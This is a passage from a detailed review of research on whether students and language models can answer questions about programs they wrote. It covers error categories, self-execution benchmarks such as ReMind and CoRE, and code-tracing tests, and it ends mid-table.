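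Here the related quality was the student's average grade across the degree, and the different one was the quality of the code. Sarne and colleagues set their thresholds before extracting the data. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the students in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Their main analysis used the third exercise, the only one on which the whole class had to take the examination. That exercise had no automatic tests, so the ceiling in the test scores and the correlations that follow come from different exercises.

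| Oral score compared with | Correlation | 95% interval | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality (discriminant) | -0.073 | -0.205 to 0.063 | Upper end below 0.30 |
| Grade average (convergent) | 0.419 | 0.294 to 0.523 | Lower end above 0.10 |

Both results met the requirement. The convergent result also held on the first two exercises, where the correlations with grade average were 0.330 and 0.392. But a grade average reflects diligence, general ability and skill at writing answers as well as programming, and any of these might help a student in a typed examination. Students who typed more got higher oral scores. Controlling for the length of their answers reduced the correlation with grade average from 0.415 to 0.349, so length explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

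The discriminant result is harder to interpret. If students write their own code, those who understand it best should generally write better code, so a correlation of zero would be a reason to doubt the oral score. A zero correlation makes sense, however, if AI help means that the quality of submitted code no longer reflects a student's ability. Sarne and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they cannot test it with their data.

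A correlation near zero could also mean that the code quality scores were poor measures of quality. In 148 of the 216 reviews for the third exercise, the AI reviewer took off points for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. Correcting this moved the correlation only to 0.002. A student's code quality scores on two exercises agreed moderately well (0.388), so the scores were not just noise.

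The grader gave almost the same score when it marked the same oral examination transcript again, but students' scores on two examinations about different exercises correlated at only 0.313. Some of that variation may be real, because a student can understand one program better than another. Short oral examinations by human staff on another course had a similar correlation of 0.34. On this evidence, one examination is a weak basis for judging an individual student, and Sarne and colleagues recommend more than one.

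Students could appeal to the teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. Only five of the 461 graded cases led to an appeal against the oral mark, and the assistants upheld all five appeals. Those five marks were therefore wrong to some degree, but students presumably appealed where the error was plain, so this does not give an error rate for the rest. The small number of appeals is not strong evidence that the other marks were right, because a student who was unhappy with a mark could also ask to resit the examination, and 54 students took at least one resit.

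### Why students answer wrongly

A student may be unable to explain a program because somebody else wrote it. A wrong answer then shows that the student does not understand the program, but it is not evidence of fragile knowledge, because the student's own knowledge did not produce the program. Copying probably does not explain most of the results from Finland, because the students there were working between 2020 and the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, and the rainfall programs were short. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen argue that anyone who had mastered the first course should have been able to answer such simple questions even about a copied solution.

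AI assistants make this explanation much more important. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website, some with a coding agent and some with a chatbot. Those who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) warns that students can fit generated code into a project and check it with tests without understanding it in much detail. In the examination at Bar-Ilan, one student could not explain a `break` statement, which ends a loop, and insisted that the loop kept running. The student then asked for a different question, saying that they had not written that line. Another student's code looked machine-made, with the same pattern repeated across four files, but the student explained it step by step and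 scored 92. A wrong answer is direct evidence only about whether a student understands the code, not about who wrote it.

Vocabulary accounts for some of the errors. On the web course, many students were writing in a second language. One of them explained that a returned value can be used elsewhere in the program while a printed value "can't be accessed", which is clumsy but close to right. Another wrote as though "event listener" and "event handler" were different things, though the course used both terms for a function that responds to an event. Such answers are hard to judge, and when a second researcher coded a sample of them, the two researchers agreed on 86%. Multiple-choice questions avoid the need to interpret written answers, but students still have to know what counts as a "variable name". The examiner at Bar-Ilan had instructions not to mark students down heavily for forgetting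 a name or an exact string, and students could choose between Hebrew and English.

Two results count against general carelessness as the explanation for the wrong answers, though the data don't rule out one-off slips. The students had little reason to take care, because the rainfall questions were worth less than a thousandth of the course points, and on the web course any answer earned the marks. If careless students gave the wrong answers and also did badly on the course, the question about variable names should show this most clearly, because it required a decision about every option. But results on that question had no connection with course points. Students who are generally careless would also tend to miss several questions, and hardly any did.

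The wording of the questions matters too. The question that gave students the most trouble after the note function was where the parameter values came from on a test page that the teachers had supplied. Common wrong answers were files in the teachers' template, so the question partly tested whether students had read code they did not write. Of the 27 students who passed the tests but then missed something, 19 got this question wrong. On the piano exercise, six students wrote that the HTML and CSS files, which describe the content and appearance of a page, run when the page opens. They may have misunderstood execution or taken "your program" to mean everything in the folder. Similarly, a student might choose the `try` line in the rainfall question while thinking of the whole block it introduces.

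An instructor who sits beside the student, as in Perkins and Martin's study, can sort out most of these cases by asking what the student meant. The Finnish researchers did not interview anyone about their wrong answers. They also did not ask the same students the same questions about someone else's program. This comparison would be especially useful, because earlier research cited by Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen found that about a third of introductory students also fail to explain short example programs they did not write. If the failure rate is the same for both, then writing a program does little to help a student explain it, and questions about students' own code may largely measure how well they read code in general.

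## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questioned about generated programs

In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen and colleagues used QLCpy, the tool from the rainfall study, to question GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead of students. GPT-4 was still in limited beta, and newer models have long since surpassed both, so the success rates are out of date. The study's design matters more, because it closely follows the method used with students and because several of its details affect how to interpret a wrong answer.

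### Six exercises, sixty programs, 399 questions

The researchers chose six Python exercises from a public collection. The tasks were to sum the odd numbers among three integers, find the longest word in a string, repeat every character in a string *n* times, average the positive numbers in a list, find the position of the longest run of consecutive integers, and zero out any row of a grid that repeats the row above.

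GPT-3.5 wrote every program. The researchers asked for three versions at a time, because asking for ten produced near copies, and repeated this until they had ten usable programs for each exercise. A usable program passed the exercise's online tests, contained nothing too advanced for the question generator, and differed from the others in its structure or in what its names meant. The resulting sixty programs include the averaging function.

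QLCpy then generated one question of each type that a program allowed. For each program, the researchers started a chat with the task description, the program and one question, and asked the model to answer and explain. They asked the remaining questions in the same chat, where the earlier answers stayed visible. They put all 399 questions to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 once, and marked the 798 answers by hand using QLCpy's answer key. An answer counted as right only if it clearly gave the correct option and no wrong one.

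| Question | Number | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names are parameters of the function? | 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Which names are variables? | 60 | 73% | 98% |
| Which is the last line inside the loop? | 50 | 40% | 72% |
| On which line does the program create this variable? | 60 | 63% | 93% |
| What role does this variable have? | 47 | 83% | 91% |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 16 | 88% | 100% |
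| How many times does the loop run on this input? | 50 | 68% | 86% |
| Which values does this variable take, in order? | 56 | 55% | 70% |
| All questions | 399 | 69% | 88% |

GPT-3.5 gave 122 wrong answers and GPT-4 gave 47. Based on the rates in the table, 18 of GPT-4's wrong answers were to the two questions that ask for a line number, 24 were to the two that require tracing, and five were to the remaining questions. The corresponding numbers for GPT-3.5 are 52, 41 and 29.

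Success also depended heavily on the exercise. On the simplest of the six, about odd numbers, GPT-4 traced the variable correctly only 20% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 80% of the time. On the exercise about consecutive integers, GPT-4 scored 60% and GPT-3.5 scored 10%. Each of these percentages comes from at most ten questions about programs that solve the same problem, so a single recurring mistake can change it a lot. The overall rates have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since all 399 questions are about programs for the same six exercises.

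### The first mistake in each explanation

The models had to explain their answers, so the researchers could look for the error behind each wrong answer. They read each explanation from the top and assigned the first error to one of ten categories. The last column below is based on their discussion of which mistakes are also typical of people. They do not say whether two of the categories are.

| First mistake | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Typical of people |
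|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the execution wrongly | 31 | 10 | Yes |
| Reads the question differently | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| Leaves out detail the answer depends on | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Takes a code element for something else | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Miscounts the lines | 30 | 13 | No |
| Explains correctly, then answers wrongly | 9 | 0 | No |
| Answers wrongly, then explains correctly | 8 | 1 | No |
| Answers wrongly, then invents a justification | 3 | 14 | No |
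| Gives an answer that is not an option | 5 | 0 | – |
| Gives no explanation | 8 | 0 | – |

Some of these mistakes resemble ones that programming students make. When GPT-3.5 was asked to pick out variable names, it correctly chose `positive_numbers` but also chose `sum`, which in that program was Python's built-in function for adding up a list. GPT-4 once traced a variable correctly except that it left out a step where the program set the variable to 0 when it was already 0. That step doesn't change the program's result, and a student could easily leave it out too.

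Other answers were logical but addressed a slightly different question. GPT-3.5 often counted an iteration of a loop only when it did the loop's main work. By that count, the loop in the averaging function runs twice on [4, -2, 6] instead of three times, because -2 is not added to the sum. GPT-3.5 misunderstood what "run" means in these answers, but it could still have fully understood what the program does.

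Other, stranger mistakes seem peculiar to models. When asked for the last line inside the loop of the averaging function, GPT-4 answered line 6 instead of line 7. Its explanation correctly placed both lines inside the loop but still concluded that the loop ends on line 6.

The paper's abstract stresses that the models make errors similar to those of novices. That describes GPT-3.5 fairly well, since 58 of its 121 errors in the table are of kinds typical of people, but only 18 of GPT-4's 46 errors are. The comparison is also indirect, because it relies on earlier research on students, and nobody sorted students' answers into the same ten categories.

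The error categories are rough. When the two researchers independently coded 54 wrong answers, their agreement had a kappa of 0.501, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Half of their disagreements came from the definition of one category, and they resolved them all by discussion before coding the rest. Even so, it can be hard to tell whether a false statement about the execution is a tracing error or an invented justification, especially for GPT-4, which almost always gave its answer before explaining it. This difficulty does not affect the success rates, because the tool supplied the right answers.

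### Line numbers and the comparison with students

Lehtinen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with students in other studies, whose success rates were above 70% on questions about a program's text and between 30% and 50% on questions that require tracing. They conclude that GPT-3.5 may do worse than most students on questions that ask for line numbers, and that both models trace better than the average student.

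The second conclusion depends on the choice of students. Caniço and Santos (2026), in *Summative Assessment of Program Comprehension in CS1 with Questions About Learners' Code*, tested 18 students on a Java course about programs they had submitted earlier. They correctly answered 74% of the questions about loop counts and 64% of those about a variable's values, better than GPT-3.5 on both and not far below GPT-4. The group was small, and the programs and the wording of the questions were different, so the comparison is only a reason for caution about treating "the average student" as a fixed benchmark.

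The pattern of results across question types is a more reliable basis for comparison than the scores themselves. Caniço and Santos's students missed at most 11% of any type of question about the program's text, but between 19% and 62% of nearly every type about its execution. GPT-3.5's results don't divide as clearly, because it did worst on the question about where the loop ends, which a person can see from the indentation. Without the two questions that ask for a line number, the models' results look much more like the students'. GPT-3.5 then answers 84% of the remaining text questions and 61% of the tracing questions correctly, and GPT-4 answers 99% and 77%.

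Much of the difference between the models and students comes from miscounting lines. Students normally work in an editor that numbers lines, but the models received the program as a block of text without line numbers, the format they use for code themselves. They often began counting after the line that defines the function. Such a miscount is weak evidence about whether a model can tell where a loop ends.

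Later work suggests that numbering the lines would help but might not be enough. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) reports that a code review system did significantly better when its model received line positions. But in preliminary tests for *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025), models often did poorly at naming faulty lines even when every line was numbered, so the researchers had the model mark the lines in the code itself. Asking a model to copy out the last line of the loop would similarly test whether it knows where the loop ends without requiring it to count lines.

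### Answering before explaining

The prompt asked the models to "answer and explain", and GPT-4 almost always did so in that order. The order matters a great deal because the model writes one token at a time. If it works through the loop first, it can use the written steps to choose an option, much as a student can trace the loop on paper before ticking a box. When it chooses first, it has to reach the answer without writing down any steps, and its explanation follows an answer it has already given.

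Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%, and the models then defended their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, falsely claiming that it equals 13 × 745.

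The researchers then asked about each of these false claims in a new session. GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and GPT-3.5 recognised 67%. Since every claim was false, a general tendency to answer "no" would raise both figures. But the models also did much better on the original questions when the prompt told them to think step by step. Their error rate was zero on one of the three sets of questions, at most 10% on another and at most 30% on the third.

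This looks much like the inert knowledge that Perkins and Martin described in students. But the 14 invented justifications in GPT-4's answers should not be attributed to fragile knowledge of programming, because a different prompt might remove many of them. Lehtinen and colleagues report from a small trial that asking for an explanation of each option before the answer seemed to improve results and reduce invention. They kept the simpler prompt because it is how a person would naturally ask. The order of answer and explanation may also be why GPT-4 did so badly on the odd-number exercise, since GPT-3.5 sometimes explained first, but the published figures are not detailed enough to tell.

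Seventeen of GPT-3.5's wrong answers came with a correct and sufficient explanation before or after the answer. An examiner talking to a student would probably treat such an answer as a slip. Counting these answers as right would raise GPT-3.5's overall success from 69% to 74%, which still leaves about a hundred wrong answers.

A model's answer may not depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning comes first. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to read a model's final answer from its internal states before it had written any reasoning. Changing those states could change the answer, and the model then sometimes made up facts to support the wrong answer. An explanation is therefore uncertain evidence of how a model reached its answer, whether it comes before or after that answer. For the same reason, the error categories describe what the models wrote more reliably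 than why they failed.

### What makes code a model's own

A student who answers questions about a program right after writing it may remember an earlier version that failed, or when they realized they needed a count. GPT-3.5 had no such memories, because a language model by itself retains nothing between chats. The model received the program in the user's message, like any other text.

The code was the model's own only in the sense that the same trained weights had produced it. That may be enough for fragile knowledge, because the term concerns the knowledge that went into the program, and in a model this knowledge lies in the weights. GPT-3.5 could write all sixty programs but could not reliably answer simple questions about them, so it fits the definition at least on the surface. However, the sixty programs were selected because they passed the tests. If many of its other attempts failed,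 the passing programs are partly a result of selection as well as knowledge.

GPT-4's wrong answers do not count as evidence of fragile knowledge, even in the thin sense, because GPT-4 wrote none of the programs and the study did not check whether it could. They are like the answers of a student who misreads a classmate's code. They show that GPT-4 sometimes misread short programs, but not that it could produce a working program without understanding it.

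A model might still recognise its own code by its style. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this "amnesic authorship attribution", since the model would have to rely on statistical regularities instead of recall. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five commercial models, including GPT-5, single solutions to programming problems and asked whether they had written them. After correction for how readily each model claimed authorship, accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. Given a pair of solutions, most models tended to claim the longer one. A trained classifier could use clues in the code to identify its author, but the models could not do so when asked.

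A model may find its own code familiar without recognizing it as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models are more certain about what comes next after reading text they generated than after reading another model's text. If familiar code is also easier to read, a model should answer questions better about its own programs. The 2024 study doesn't test this, because it doesn't ask GPT-3.5 the same questions about programs by other authors. *ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) later made this comparison for predicting program outputs, and all five models did best on their own code.

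The researchers could also have asked their questions in the chat where GPT-3.5 wrote the programs. That would be closer to the student's situation, because the model could draw on more than the finished text, which is all it has when a program is pasted into a new chat. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can check what they have produced against internal traces of what they had been about to produce.

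This wouldn't necessarily improve the answers. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models without a reasoning mode were only about a third as likely to recover from an error in their own reply as from the same error in the user's message. Tsui's conclusion covers only the error's place in the conversation, not who wrote it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors in code and documents that it had generated. It found 28% of them in the original session and 27% in a fresh one, but this is weak evidence because Song had to discard some unreliable records.

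In the 2024 study, the program was in the user's message, but the model's previous answers were in its own turns, where, according to Tsui's result, it is least likely to correct an error. A model that was wrong about where a loop ended might then have repeated the mistake when answering the next question about that loop. Some of the 169 wrong answers may therefore have resulted from earlier ones, which a fresh chat for every question would have prevented.

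Caniço and Santos's test is a closer human parallel to questioning a model in a new chat than the rainfall study is. At least two weeks after the first six weeks of the course had ended, their students answered questions about programs they had written during that period. The students presumably still remembered something about how they wrote the programs, but, like the model, they had to read the code again.

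### Later models

Lehtinen and colleagues published their programs, questions, answers and scripts, but nobody appears to have repeated the study on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have continued to develop questions about learners' code, mainly for use with students.

The closest work on newer models uses code that the models did not write. *CodeSense* (2025) includes questions about loop counts and variable values in real-world software, and *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) looks for recurring mistakes in how four reasoning models trace code. On short programs, the best models no longer make most of the tracing errors seen in 2024. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) tested 13 models on tracing tasks for beginners and found that the frontier models solve them reliably, while models with up to 14 billion parameters still struggle. Spiess,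 Devanbu and Barr (2026) report that GPT-5.2 scores 99% on a standard output-prediction test but does much worse when they alter the inputs.

Lehtinen and colleagues suggested that researchers could use models' wrong answers to supplement data from students. That made sense when the models still made plenty of mistakes. In the 2026 study of misconceptions, the models had to make students' mistakes on purpose, and those tuned for code failed because they went back to executing the program correctly.

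## Five models predicting what their own programs do

In the 2024 study, GPT-4 answered questions about programs that GPT-3.5 had written. In *ReMind*, Gao and colleagues instead asked each model about its own programs. In their test, which they call self-execution, a model reads a program it wrote and an input, then predicts the output without running the program.

The five models are GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, which the researchers count twice because they ran it at low and at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. Only R1 and o1 have a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but the prompt told all five to reason step by step. GPT-4's tendency to answer first and explain afterwards should therefore matter much less here. These models are now about two years old, and newer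 ones trace short programs better.

### Problems that every model could solve

The problems came from two public collections. HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks. LiveCodeBench gathers problems from programming contests, and Gao and colleagues used those published from October 2023 onwards, which is after o1's training data ends. Every model wrote a solution to each problem, and the researchers kept a problem only if all five solutions passed every test. That left 152 problems from HumanEval, with an average of 6.9 tests each, and 328 from LiveCodeBench, with an average of 14.6.

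This filter ensures that every model faces the same problems and that every program works. It also removes any problem that at least one model failed to solve. The hardest problems that a strong model like o1 solved are therefore probably missing, and those are where it would be most likely to write a working program without understanding it well.

### One wrong output fails the program

A program scores 1 if the model correctly predicts its output on every test and 0 otherwise. One wrong prediction out of fifteen therefore gives the same score as fifteen wrong predictions. Accuracy is the average score over all programs.

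If a model predicts each of a program's *m* outputs correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability *p*ᵐ. On LiveCodeBench, o1 at high effort scored 64%. With *m* = 14.6, that gives a *p* of about 0.97. So if errors are independent, a model that gets at least one output wrong for more than a third of its programs still predicts about 97% of individual outputs correctly.

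| Model | HumanEval: all outputs right | Implied rate per test | LiveCodeBench: all outputs right | Implied rate per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 91.8% | 42.1% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 97.8% | 48.8% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 98.8% | 57.3% | 96.3% |
| o1, low effort | 96.1% | 99.4% | 61.6% | 96.7% |
| o1, high effort | 97.4% | 99.6% | 64.0% | 97.0% |

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that misreads a condition may go wrong on every test that depends on it. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* reports both the number of wrong predictions and the number of programs they came from, which makes it possible to check this. In that study, DeepSeek-R1 traced reference solutions to 263 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems on five ordinary inputs each. It got 118 of the 1,315 outputs wrong, or 9%. If those errors had been independent,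 they would have affected about 99 programs, but they affected only 62. R1 was right on all five inputs for 76% of the programs. From that 76%, the formula would estimate 95% accuracy per test, when the true rate was 91%.

The 97% estimate for o1 is therefore generous. The highest rate per test compatible with its score is 97.5%, which assumes it got only one output wrong on each program it failed. If it instead got 38% of the outputs wrong on those programs, as R1 did in the other study, its rate would be about 86%.

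Gao and colleagues treat the difference between a model's score and 100% as the gap between its ability to write code and its ability to reason about it. The largest gap they cite is 44.7 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval. But the researchers dropped every problem that any model failed, so the 100% does not measure how well the models write code. The size of the gap also depends on the number of tests. A student who traced nine inputs out of ten correctly would get every output right on a typical LiveCodeBench program only about 21% of the time, and adding tests would push that figure towards zero even if the student traced just as well. Predicting a program's outputs means working through up to fifteen calculations without running the program, while its author only has to write it correctly once and let a computer do the calculations.

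The scores still fall short of a perfect tracer's, which would be 100% with any number of tests. But o1's results on HumanEval look more like occasional slips than an inability to follow its own code. GPT-4o-mini's results are harder to explain as slips, because even on the generous estimate it gets about one output in twelve wrong on short programs it wrote itself.

The larger number of tests may explain part of the drop in scores from HumanEval to LiveCodeBench, which Gao and colleagues attribute to weak generalisation to complex problems. GPT-4o-mini's implied accuracy per test is higher on LiveCodeBench, so the extra tests alone could account for its lower score. For o1 at high effort, more than doubling the number of tests would have lowered the score only from 97% to about 95%. The score fell to 64%, so most of the drop must have another cause, presumably that the programs are harder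 to trace.

### What went wrong in the traces

One of DeepSeek-V3's programs counts the numbers in a list that are greater than 10 and have odd first and last digits. Here it is with some variables renamed:

```
 1  def specialFilter(nums):
 2      count = 0
 3      for n in nums:
 4          if n > 10:
 5              digits = str(abs(n))
 6              first = int(digits[0])
 7              last = int(digits[-1])
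 8              if first % 2 != 0 and last % 2 != 0:
 9                  count += 1
10      return count
```

For [71, -2, -33, 75, 21, 19], the program returns 3, because it counts 71, 75 and 19. DeepSeek-V3 predicted 4. It let -33 through the condition on line 4, as if `abs` had already removed the minus sign. The program doesn't call `abs` until line 5, where it has no effect because every number that reaches it is greater than 10. This looks much like fragile knowledge, because the model put an unnecessary call into a correct program and then misjudged when it applies. But this is a single example, and programmers sometimes add a redundant safeguard on purpose.

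In another case, DeepSeek-V3 traced a program by GPT-4o-mini that finds the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Near the end, it replaced the minimum so far, -33, with -4, and so gave the wrong answer. It had treated -4 as less than -33, an error that has little to do with who wrote the program, though Gao and colleagues use it to illustrate the difficulty of reading another model's code. Earlier in the same trace, DeepSeek-V3 had also denied that 100 is less than infinity. That mistake didn't affect the answer, because the next number would have replaced the minimum anyway, so a model can reach the right output despite a wrong step.

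Many errors are miscalculations. In the study of reasoning traces, they made up just over half of R1's errors on ordinary LiveCodeBench inputs. One HumanEval program computes an MD5 hash, which takes dozens of steps of bit-by-bit arithmetic, and Claude Sonnet 4 got the hash wrong. Few programmers would try to compute one by hand, so a wrong answer is little evidence that the model misunderstands the program.

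Models could also recover many correct answers using a procedure that Gao and colleagues built, also called ReMind. The model rewrites the program in several ways and traces every version. Ordinary software then draws a control-flow graph, which shows the orders in which parts of the program can run. The model checks its traces against this graph and revises any that take an impossible path. The table shows the results for the models' own LiveCodeBench programs.

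| Model | Step-by-step tracing | With rewriting and a majority vote | With the control-flow check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.1% | 43.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 54.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3% | 64.6% | 78.7% |
| o1, low effort | 61.6% | 65.8% | 74.4% |
| o1, high effort | 64.0% | 69.5% | 80.8% |

A majority vote can cancel out random slips, and the middle column may reflect only that. The control-flow check helps every model more than voting does. It doesn't supply the answer, so it is rather like the hints that Perkins and Martin's instructors gave students. DeepSeek-V3 could evidently follow many of the programs it had failed on once the check pointed to the faulty step. GPT-4o-mini gained much less, so its errors on these programs may have a more basic cause.

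### The same problems with another author's code

Gao and colleagues asked models the same questions about their own programs and other models' programs, a comparison the Finnish studies did not make with students. All five models had solved every problem, so each could also trace the other four models' solutions, with the same inputs and the same correct outputs. The researchers then had each model rewrite the others' programs in its own way before tracing them. The table gives the percentage of programs for which the model predicted every output correctly, averaged over the four other models where that applies.

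| Model | HumanEval: own code | Others' code | Others' code, rewritten | LiveCodeBench: own code | Others' code | Others' code, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 42.1 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 40.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1 | 82.3 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| o1, low effort | 96.1 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 61.6 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
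| o1, high effort | 97.4 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 64.0 | 57.9 | 59.8 |

On both benchmarks, every model did best on its own code. One model writing clearer code than the others cannot explain this, because all five would then have done best on that model's code.

Some of the leads are tiny. GPT-4o-mini scored 55.3% on its own HumanEval programs and 53.9% on those that o1 wrote at high effort, a difference of one or two programs. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest lead, scoring 85.5% on its own HumanEval programs but only between 48.7% and 55.3% on programs it did not write. The scoring rule magnifies this drop too. If errors were independent, the drop would correspond to per-test accuracy falling from about 98% to 91%, and Gao and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes failed a program because of a few tests.

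On HumanEval, rewriting raised the score in 17 of the 20 pairings of a model with another author, left two unchanged and lowered one. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the score in all 20. The amount recovered varied a lot. DeepSeek-V3 made up most of its loss on LiveCodeBench but only about 5 of 33 points on HumanEval.

Gao and colleagues take these gains as proof that the models are biased towards their own style. That is plausible, but they do not report how well a model does when it rewrites its own code and traces only the new version. Rewriting combined with a majority vote also raised every model's score on its own programs, which had no unfamiliar style to remove, so some of the benefit may come from going over the program again. However, a model sometimes changes what a program does while rewriting it, and these errors would hide part of the benefit.

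### Easier tracing or better recall

Familiar code may be easier for a model to trace, just as programmers find code in their own style easier to follow. Or the model may recognize the problem from the code and recall its answers, so that it doesn't need to trace the program.

That depends partly on what the prompt contained. *CodeMind* (2024) treats a model's use of a specification and test data as a weaker sign of code reasoning than following an input through to the output, because the model can rely on the natural language. Gao and colleagues define the model's input as the program and one test input, without the task description or the expected output. They do not print their prompt, but *CoRE*, a 2026 follow-up led by the same researchers, prints its own. That prompt contains worked examples with unrelated functions, then a function and a call to it with the result left blank. The model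 must give the actual output even if the function is incorrect. If the earlier prompt was similar, the models could not copy an answer from it or consult the task description.

The models could still recognise the problem. One sample in the *CoRE* data is a function called `fizz_buzz`, which counts how often the digit 7 appears in certain multiples of 11 or 13. HumanEval uses the same name for this task, and its public description gives the sample's input and output, 78 and 2, as an example. A model that remembered the example could answer without reading the code. Every program in the self-execution test was correct, so recalling the output the task calls for would always have been enough.

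*Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes code reasoning as involving both reasoning and recall. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* proposes checking whether the intermediate values a model predicts are consistent with each other, to rule out "suspiciously correct" outputs.

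But remembering the expected outputs cannot by itself explain why models do better on their own code, because those outputs are the same whoever wrote the program. If DeepSeek-V3 had only remembered them, it should have done as well on R1's programs as on its own. It did worse on R1's, so its answers depended on the text of the program. Recall can explain the difference only if a model remembers the outputs better when it reads its own code than when it reads another model's.

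Some evidence supports this narrower idea. DeepSeek-V3's lead on its own code was 33 points on HumanEval, which has been public for years, but only 9 points on the more recent LiveCodeBench problems. The leads of R1 and o1 also shrank. Memory would produce this pattern, but so would harder programs, if calculation errors became common enough to outweigh any benefit from a familiar style. The LiveCodeBench problems also may not be new to every model, since the researchers chose their dates to suit o1's training data.

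In *CoRE*, which includes newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, models still typically did best on code from their own family. *CoRE* also tested whether models could predict values partway through a run. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 predicted every output correctly for 85% of problems but answered only 19% of these intermediate questions on average. The low figure may reflect how GPT-5 responded to the prompt more than any use of shortcuts. GPT-5 reached 65% when told to go step by step, and the older Claude 3.7 reached 62% with the plain prompt.

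Training offers better evidence that models can really trace their own code. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) started with CWM, the model trained partly on records of running programs. They trained it further on plain-language explanations of program runs, predicting outputs and solving contest problems. Scored one output at a time, it predicted the outputs of its own solutions with 80.2% accuracy on one set of problems and 86.5% on another, compared with 57.7% and 68.6% for the published version of CWM. Some of these solutions were incorrect, so the model could not always have predicted their outputs correctly by giving the answer the problem called for.

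A version trained only to predict outputs scored 86.1% on programs by another model, Qwen3-32B. This is close to the 85.0% and 88.6% it scored in the self-execution comparison, so after this training, who wrote a program seems to matter little. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Maimon and colleagues did not match the programs problem by problem, so they could have missed a small advantage for familiar code.

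## Tracing longer programs in 2026

Researchers have mostly tested tracing on short programs. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can predict the output of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and with one given input. A language model wrote the functions, and the researchers kept only those that had no heavy arithmetic and that, in their opinion, a good programmer could work through in about a minute without writing anything down.

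One function in the CRUXEval benchmark removes every *a* from the end of a string and then every *e*. Given `xxxxaaee`, it returns `xxxxaa`, because the string ends in *e* and the first step therefore removes nothing. GPT-4 incorrectly answered `xxxx`. Across the benchmark, it predicted 63% of outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it first wrote out its reasoning. By 2026, models were scoring close to the maximum, according to *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), so CRUXEval no longer distinguishes the best ones.

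### Four questions about one program

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) presents a harder benchmark of 400 cases from 371 programs. Most are solutions to hard contest problems, and the rest are textbook algorithms and one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. A model gets the code and an input but no tools, so it cannot run the code. The models did not write these programs, so the scores measure how well they trace code in general, not how well they understand code they wrote.

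One of the contest programs reads a string `S` of zeros and ones. This is its main part:

```
 1  cnt0 = cnt1 = 0
 2  ans = 0
 3  for ch in S:
 4      if ch == '0':
 5          dp0 = 1
 6          dp1 = cnt0 + cnt1
 7      else:
 8          dp0 = cnt1
 9          dp1 = cnt0 + 1
10      ans += dp1
11      cnt0, cnt1 = (dp0, dp1)
12  print(ans)
```

The loop takes one character at a time. For a 0, it sets `dp0` to 1 and `dp1` to the sum of the two counts. For a 1, it sets `dp0` to the old `cnt1`, and `dp1` to the old `cnt0` plus 1. In both cases, line 10 adds `dp1` to the answer, and line 11 copies the new values into the counts for the next pass. On the input 00110, the trace looks like this:

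| Character | `dp0` (new `cnt0`) | `dp1` (new `cnt1`) | `ans` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. Predicting this is the short-output task. The other three tasks use a much longer input, in this case 01 repeated 501 times:

| Task | What the model must predict | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
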